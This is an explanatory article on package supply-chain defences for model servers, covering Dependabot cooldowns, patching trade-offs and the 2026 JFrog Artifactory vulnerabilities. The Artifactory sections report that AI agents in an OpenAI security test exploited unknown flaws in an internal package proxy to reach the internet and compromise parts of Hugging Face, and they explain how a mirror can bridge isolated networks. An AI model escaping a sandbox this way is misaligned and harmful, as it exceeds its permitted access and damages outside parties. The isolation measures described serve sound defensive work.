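Dependabot, GitHub's update bot, automates part of that work. It looks for new versions of a project's packages and opens a pull request, a proposed change that the maintainers can accept or reject. Since July 2025, maintainers have been able to make it wait until a release reaches a certain age.

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) covered 1,462 of the 10,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, all those that were active and had a working Dependabot configuration. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them (9.2%) had adopted a cooldown. The rate was 13.6% for Python packages installed with pip, but the team found no reliable difference in adoption between the package systems of different programming languages.

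Adopters tended to have more contributors, more pull requests from the bot and a published security policy. The team could identify a reason for 92 of the 135 decisions, and 83 of those involved security. In 43 cases, a tool that checks configuration files for risky settings had issued a warning. Many projects adopted a cooldown because of such a warning, which suggests that defaults strongly influence what maintainers do.

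Most repositories chose one simple delay. Because a project can use several package systems, the team counted each system's settings separately. Of the 244 configurations with a general delay, 157 (64.3%) used seven days, and the rest ranged from two to 42 days. Fewer than a tenth set different delays for large and small updates. Only five repositories exempted particular packages, either because the same organisation maintained them, because they were security-critical libraries that needed fast patches, or because the delay was blocking automated tests.

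No repository permanently removed cooldowns. Three removed them while investigating why Dependabot had stopped opening pull requests, then restored them. Tanaka and colleagues caution that the popularity of seven-day cooldowns doesn't show that seven days is the best delay or that cooldowns prevent attacks.

On 14 July 2026, after the study's observation period, GitHub made a three-day wait the default for ordinary updates. Security updates still open immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026).

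Dependabot's cooldown delays only the updates that Dependabot proposes. A developer who installs a package by hand still gets the newest release, so a server's build also needs a cooldown set in its installer. The Python installer uv has such a setting. Nesbitt's *package managers need to cool down* (2026) found at least ten names for the same option, which can make it tedious to set up across several languages.

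### What a week's wait costs

Two formulas can express the trade-off between waiting and updating. Let m be the number of malicious releases a year among the packages a server uses, w the wait in days, and T the time before a registry removes a malicious release. Let v be the number of security fixes a year and r the days needed to test and roll out an update.

```
malicious installs a year        at most m × P(T > w)
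vulnerable package-days a year   v × (w + r)
```

P(T > w) is the chance that a malicious release is still available after the wait. The first formula gives an upper limit because the server may skip that release anyway. A vulnerable package-day is one day on which one package is missing a security fix that is already available.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that m is 2, v is 24 and r is 3. Suppose also that 25% of malicious releases last longer than three days, 20% longer than seven and 15% longer than 14. In the last column, the operator exempts the six most urgent fixes from the wait.

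| Wait | Malicious installs a year, at most | Vulnerable package-days | With six urgent fixes exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 72 | 72 |
| 3 days | 0.5 | 144 | 126 |
| 7 days | 0.4 | 240 | 198 |
| 14 days | 0.3 | 408 | 324 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first three days of waiting, which prevent up to 1.5 malicious installs for 72 extra package-days, or 48 package-days per install prevented. Extending the wait from three days to seven prevents another 0.1 installs for 96 more package-days, or 960 per install prevented. The ratios depend on the invented numbers, but the pattern holds whenever registries remove most malware within a few days.

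By comparison, an operator who froze the list for a year would miss each fix for half a year on average, or about 4,380 package-days in total. Even a two-week wait adds up to less than a tenth of that, so the danger of pinning comes mostly from forgetting to update the pins.

The two columns can't simply be added together. A malicious package can steal keys as soon as it runs, while an ordinary flaw does harm only if an attacker can reach it and knows how to use it. A day without a fix is much more dangerous for a server open to the internet than for one that only a few colleagues can reach, so there is more reason to keep the wait short for the public server.

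Removal times support a short wait before installing new releases, at least for popular packages. PyPI took 2 hours and 32 minutes to quarantine the first malicious LiteLLM release in March, well above LiteLLM's own estimate of about 40 minutes, and the malicious versions had more than 119,000 downloads in that time. In 2025, PyPI staff handled 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day (PyPI, 2025). These times are measured from when a package is reported, so the package is online for longer. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 well-known attacks and concludes that a cooldown could have filtered out most of them.

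Well-known attacks are a biased sample, though, because they mostly involve popular packages that many people watch and exclude malware that is still undiscovered. He and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which malicious packages stayed available for 209 days on average. A few very old cases may have raised that average, but that figure is a reason to expect less protection from a cooldown when a package has few users. Datadog Security Labs adds that attackers may delay their malware until the cooldown is over.

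### Exempting urgent fixes

If the operator exempts all 24 security fixes from the wait, as Dependabot does by default, the number of vulnerable package-days falls back to 72, however long the wait is. Ordinary updates still wait, so the operator seems to get both benefits.

The exemption works only if someone labels the fix as a security update. The Transformers fix of March 2026 had no severity rating, so a tool would have treated it as an ordinary update. An operator who updated regularly with a seven-day cooldown would still have installed it more than two months before the CVE record appeared.

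An attacker could also try to use the exemption by describing a malicious release as an urgent fix. If the operator's tool trusts the publisher's description, an attacker with a stolen publishing token can skip the wait. If attackers succeeded with a quarter of the malicious releases in the example, the upper limit on malicious installs under a seven-day wait would double from 0.4 to 0.8 a year.

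Commenters on Brockmeier (2026), *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*, debated this problem. One suggested letting a release skip the wait only if it had a CVE number. Another replied that anyone can get one, and the first answered that an attacker would hardly want to draw that much attention to a malicious upload. Both have a point, so a CVE number is better used to prompt a review of the release than to approve it automatically.

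A safer exemption would require an advisory from someone other than the package's publisher and allow only the exact version named in it. If the tool installed the newest version instead, an attacker who had hijacked the project could publish a release just after the genuine fix, and the tool would install that. For a small number of urgent fixes, a person can also compare the new files with the old ones before approving them.

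### Who finds the malware

Critics object that a cooldown works only if somebody else installs the malware first. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson calls this free-riding "on the pain and suffering of others". Critics argue that if everyone waited a week, nobody would discover any malware during that week.

William Woodruff, whose blog posts did much to popularise cooldowns, replied that cooldowns rely mainly on security companies, which earn money by finding malware quickly and can do so without anyone being infected first. Brockmeier reports that Woodruff also thinks universal adoption is unrealistic because some people will always want the newest version.

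The two attacks on LiteLLM support different sides. In March, a victim raised the alarm and PyPI received 13 user reports, but in October security companies found the malware first. Woodruff is probably right about malware that scanners can recognise, but Paterson's objection still applies to malware that can be detected only when it runs.

Paterson prefers an upload queue, in which the registry holds every new release for a few days before distributing it. Scanners could examine the release during that time, and the registry would notify the project's maintainers, who could then spot an upload they hadn't made. Stolen publishing tokens would also be less useful to attackers. Debian already makes packages wait between two and ten days before they enter its testing version. A queue would protect people who never configure anything, including a developer who installs one package by hand, but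 it would need its own exemption for urgent fixes, which attackers could exploit in the same way.

Alternatively, a few maintainers could review updates on everyone's behalf. In a second simulation, He and colleagues had the maintainers of 100 carefully chosen npm packages pin their dependencies and review every update. This cut the expected spread of an attack by 30%. The reduction was 76% when those packages could also pass their complete locked dependency lists on to users, which npm doesn't currently allow. Both figures are optimistic because the simulated reviewers caught every malicious update immediately.

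As of April 2026, PyPI had announced no plans for an upload queue. In September, Willison (2026), a software developer, still considered cooldowns the best available defence but acknowledged that they depend on someone else spotting the attack. An operator can reduce that dependence by scanning new releases during the wait and reporting anything suspicious.

### Keeping the list current

A locked list with a short cooldown looks like the best policy for most model servers, provided that someone regularly does the following work:

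- After each build, record every package in the image, including transitive dependencies. Cisco Talos, a security research group, advises organisations to keep such an inventory and follow news of security incidents. Without one, an operator can't tell whether a newly reported package is on the server.
- Compare the inventory with new advisories every day, and make one person responsible for deciding which fixes skip the wait. Liu and colleagues suggest paying most attention to packages that are widely used or have many known flaws.
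- Update the lock file on a fixed schedule, such as once a week, even if there are no alerts. This brings in fixes that nobody has labelled.
- Test each update by loading the actual models and comparing their answers with earlier ones. The test machine should have no valuable credentials, because malware that got past the cooldown would run there first.
- Rebuild the image and restart the servers. A corrected lock file does nothing for a container that is still running the old packages.
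- Review exemptions and old pins, and remove those whose reason has gone.
- Remove packages that the server doesn't use.

In the second formula, r is the time for testing and rollout, and it applies to every security fix, including urgent ones. Cutting r from three days to one in the example would reduce the package-days under a seven-day wait from 240 to 192. Automated tests could save a lot of work for vLLM operators, who needed three security upgrades in a few months.

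Removing packages is the only task on the list that reduces both risks, because a package that isn't installed needs no fixes and can't deliver malware. A server that runs a PyTorch model rarely needs TensorFlow, Django or Ansible, which had most of the flaws in Liu and colleagues' study. If the operator in the example removed enough packages to halve both m and v, a seven-day wait would leave at most 0.2 malicious installs and 120 vulnerable package-days a year.

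## JFrog Artifactory in 2026: when the package mirror itself needs patching

A package mirror is a convenient place to enforce pins, cooldowns and lists of approved packages, because every installation goes through it. It also lets operators install packages on servers without internet access. Many companies use JFrog's Artifactory as their mirror. Between 27 July and 28 August 2026, JFrog disclosed 43 flaws in Artifactory, and attackers began exploiting the most serious one three days after it became public.

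### How a mirror supplies a closed sandbox

Suppose a sandbox may contact only one address, the company's mirror. When a model needs scikit-learn, pip asks the mirror for it instead of PyPI:

```
sandbox               may contact only the mirror
└── package mirror    sends its stored copy, if it has one
    └── PyPI          supplies the file if the mirror has no copy
```

The sandbox downloads packages through the mirror instead of directly from PyPI, so the operator can block all its other traffic. But the mirror can reach both the sandbox and the internet, and it makes outside requests on behalf of code in the sandbox. A flaw in the mirror can therefore connect two networks that the operator meant to keep apart. Like the internal registry at Hugging Face in 2024, a mirror can also spread one altered file to many machines.

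JFrog's *Remote Repositories* calls this arrangement a proxy rather than a mirror, because Artifactory fetches a file only when someone requests it. Administrators can limit what it fetches with lists of permitted and excluded paths. They can also switch a repository to "Offline", after which it serves only files it has already stored. These settings are part of Artifactory, so an intruder with administrator rights could change them. A separate firewall that blocks Artifactory's internet access would still work.

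### A private mirror at Databricks

Model deployment on Databricks, a cloud data platform, is an ordinary example of using a private mirror with restricted egress. When a customer deploys a model, Databricks builds a container image and installs the model's packages in it. According to Databricks' *Use custom Python libraries with Model Serving*, an administrator can make a private mirror, such as Artifactory, the default source for these packages.

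The administrator can also limit outgoing connections to a list of destinations, as Databricks' *Manage network policies for serverless egress control* explains. Databricks enforces the list while it builds the image, so if a package comes from an unlisted source, the build fails and the model doesn't start. The administrator then looks up the blocked destination in a log and decides whether to add it. A dry-run mode records forbidden connections without blocking them, so the administrator can draw up most of the list before enforcing it.

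With a private mirror, the allowlist may need only one package source. Much of the upkeep then moves to the mirror, and Databricks lists missing packages, expired credentials and connection problems as common causes of failed builds. The filter also allows any domain that shares an IP address with an allowed one.

The restrictions still apply after the build, while the model serves requests. One policy covers the whole workspace, so a mirror that the administrator allowed for the build apparently stays reachable from the running model, which no longer needs it.

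### Four upgrades in five weeks

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in one of its security tests had used previously unknown flaws in the company's self-hosted Artifactory to reach the internet, and had then compromised parts of Hugging Face. The test environment had a common design. According to OpenAI (2026), it allowed network access only for installing packages through an internal proxy and cache.

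OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog, which published fixes on 27 July. Three more rounds followed in JFrog's list of advisories:

| Published in 2026 | Flaws | Fixed version, 7.161 branch | Fixed version, 7.146 branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July | 13 | 7.161.15 | 7.146.34 |
| 12 August | 25 | 7.161.16 | 7.146.35 |
| 25 August | 4 | 7.161.19 | 7.146.36 |
| 28 August | 1 | 7.161.20 | 7.146.38 |

The same list has only 20 flaws for December 2021 to January 2026. The jump is probably due more to closer scrutiny than to worse code, since OpenAI's models found further flaws while the company reviewed the incident.

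The last round had only one flaw, CVE-2026-82329, but it was the worst. MITRE's *Potential authentication bypass leading to administrative access in Artifactory* (2026) gives it a severity of 9.8 out of 10. In the default configuration, anyone who could reach the server over the network might become an administrator without logging in. Taking the mirror off the public internet keeps outsiders from reaching such a flaw, but every sandbox that installs packages from the mirror still can.

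JFrog released the fix on a Friday, and attacks began the following Monday. One victim that day was OpenInfra Europe, the regional hub of a foundation that supports open-source cloud software. Zorz (2026), in *OpenInfra Europe's JFrog Artifactory instance breached, packages potentially compromised*, reports that OpenInfra noticed the intrusion only on 15 September, when its server refused access to a legitimate user. OpenInfra told everyone who had downloaded packages from the server since 28 August to stop using them. Pinned hashes would have protected users only if the hashes were recorded before the intrusion.

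Bissett (2026) reports in *JFrog Patched Every Supported Artifactory Branch in a Day* that CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 2 September and gave US federal agencies until 5 September to act. Many projects use a seven-day cooldown for packages, but that would have been too long to wait before patching the mirror itself.

Severity scores were a poor guide to which of the other flaws attackers would use. On 27 August, CISA had listed an Artifactory flaw with a score of only 5.3. CISA added two more on 11 September, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026). One of these, CVE-2026-42016, affects versions before 7.133.11. JFrog's *Artifactory End of Life* dates the 7.133.12 release to 2 March, so customers who installed it as a routine update had the fix nearly five months before JFrog disclosed the flaw.

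Wiz estimated that 49% to 62% of the Artifactory servers it could reach still had at least one of three flaws that attackers were using, according to TecnoAndroid's *JFrog Artifactory sotto attacco*. Upgrading doesn't remove an intruder who already has an account or a long-lived access token, so operators who upgraded late also had to look for unfamiliar administrators and tokens. One expert quoted in SC Media's *JFrog Artifactory flaw exploited days after patch release* advised replacing every administrator token on any self-hosted server that had run a vulnerable version.

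### Hosted and self-hosted customers

Customers of JFrog's hosted service had nothing to install because JFrog had already protected the affected servers. Self-hosted customers had to notice each advisory, find the right release for their branch, test it and interrupt the mirror to install it. JFrog also offered a temporary workaround for CVE-2026-82329, which was to add a secret key to the configuration and restart a service.

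JFrog had to fix that flaw in six release branches. It releases a new minor version to self-hosted customers about once a quarter, compared with once a week for the hosted service, and supports each one for 18 months, so about six are in support at any time. This lets customers put off large upgrades, but JFrog has to prepare and test the same fix several times.

Patching was harder for customers on older branches. Support for 7.104 ended on 30 July, in the middle of the patching. Bissett points out that JFrog's advisory doesn't specify whether this branch has the flaw. But the MITRE record, which JFrog submitted, lists every version before 7.111.21 as affected, so anyone still using 7.104 should assume that it is vulnerable. There is no patch for 7.104, so these customers must move to a newer branch. Those who chose 7.111, the oldest branch with a fix, had eight weeks before its support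 ended too.

According to JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. OpenAI worked directly with JFrog, so its speed is a poor guide to how quickly an ordinary customer could patch. JFrog also says monitoring and updates take more effort on self-hosted systems.

JFrog has continued to release patches, with 7.173.17 on 2 November and 7.173.18 the next day, according to *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*. In the public note for 7.173.18, JFrog discloses only that a patch is available, and customers must log in or contact support for the details. This may slow down attackers who study fixes, but operators can't judge from the public notes how urgent an upgrade is.

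A hosted mirror is the better choice for a company without staff to do this work. But it sits outside the company's network, so a company that wants no internet connection at all has to host its own.

### What safer arrangements cost

The easiest improvement is to give each workload its own read-only credential and turn off anonymous access. A workload can then download packages but not upload or replace them, and the operator can revoke one credential without affecting the rest. Adding or fixing a package takes no extra work, because the mirror still fetches it on request. The operator does have to issue and renew the credentials, usually with a script. Such scripts may soon need changes, since JFrog's *Artifactory Release Notes* says that the current interfaces for managing users, tokens and permissions will be removed from the hosted service on 30 January 2027.

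These measures depend on Artifactory's own checks, and many of the 2026 flaws were in those checks. By JFrog's descriptions, at least eight of the 43 flaws could be exploited without an account. Another let ordinary users obtain an administrator's token. CVE-2026-42018, one of the flaws attackers used, could give an outsider an internal token even with anonymous access turned off.

A stronger arrangement is a reviewed snapshot, a fixed collection of packages on a mirror that cannot fetch anything. JFrog describes the procedure for a fully disconnected network. Someone lists the wanted packages and versions, downloads them to a connected Artifactory server, exports them and imports them on the disconnected one. Reviewers can examine the files between export and import. Someone has to repeat the procedure for every urgent security fix and whenever a model needs another package, including any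 transitive dependencies that are missing.

A disconnected server also needs extra maintenance. JFrog requires customers to install a new licence file by hand within 14 days of a new contract. Security updates can be harder to install too. Version 7.117.8, released in July 2025, fixed a known vulnerability but tried to download resources from a public address whenever it ran. JFrog's *Artifactory 7.117.8 Self-Hosted* (2025) advised customers who blocked that address not to install the update, so they had to wait longer for the fix.

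JFrog's *One Way Network Access* describes a compromise that uses two Artifactory servers. The internal server can open connections to the external one through a filtering gateway, but nothing outside can open a connection inward. New packages arrive faster than on a disconnected network because nobody has to carry them across. However, the operator has two servers to patch, and there is still a path outward because the internal server fetches packages on request.

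The last option is to install every package in the image beforehand and run the model with no network access except the connection that delivers requests. The running code then can't reach the mirror, so it can't exploit the mirror's flaws. Building the image still requires packages, so the build should run in a sandbox and preferably install them from a reviewed snapshot.

Databricks supports an approach in between, in which MLflow packs all of a model's dependencies as wheels and stores them with the model. Each time MLflow does this, it creates a new version of the model. If NumPy needs a security fix and 20 models use it, someone has to create and deploy 20 new versions.

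| Arrangement | Adding a package | Applying a security fix | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only credentials, no anonymous access | No extra step | Reinstall the package | Artifactory's own access checks |
| Two servers with a one-way connection | A short delay for filtering and scanning | The same delay, then reinstall | Prompt patches on both servers |
| Reviewed snapshot | Download, review and import it with its dependencies | The same, then reinstall | Good reviews, and a firewall around the mirror |
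| Complete image | Rebuild and redeploy each image that needs it | Rebuild and redeploy each affected image | The security of the build machine |

The complete image is worth the additional work for a server that runs strangers' models. The server's packages change only when someone deploys a new version, so it gains little from a live connection to a mirror. Developers who try new packages every day gain much more from a live connection, and could use it on machines that hold no valuable data or credentials.

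### OpenAI's new isolation

After the July incident, OpenAI changed both the sandbox and the network around it. It now requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run in virtual-machine sandboxes. According to The Stack, OpenAI chose microVMs over containers and gVisor because it considered microVMs better separated from the host's kernel.

A virtual machine alone wouldn't block a route through a service the sandbox is allowed to use. OpenAI therefore added two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster, so that a mistake in one doesn't necessarily open a path to the internet. Other controls are meant to stop a workload, or a service an attacker has taken over, from changing its own network limits. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that sandboxed code can still reach.

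High-risk workloads are no longer allowed to reach the internet, either directly or through another system. If a particular task needs online material, they can use a service that holds stored copies. Other research workloads can use the same service to fetch live pages, but only if OpenAI approves the case. This is close to a reviewed snapshot, with exceptions for work that needs a live connection.

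OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the changes brought "great cost and delays" to its research. The company first paused its most advanced models wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then checked each workload before letting it resume. On 18 August, about four weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident, a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to the new environment.
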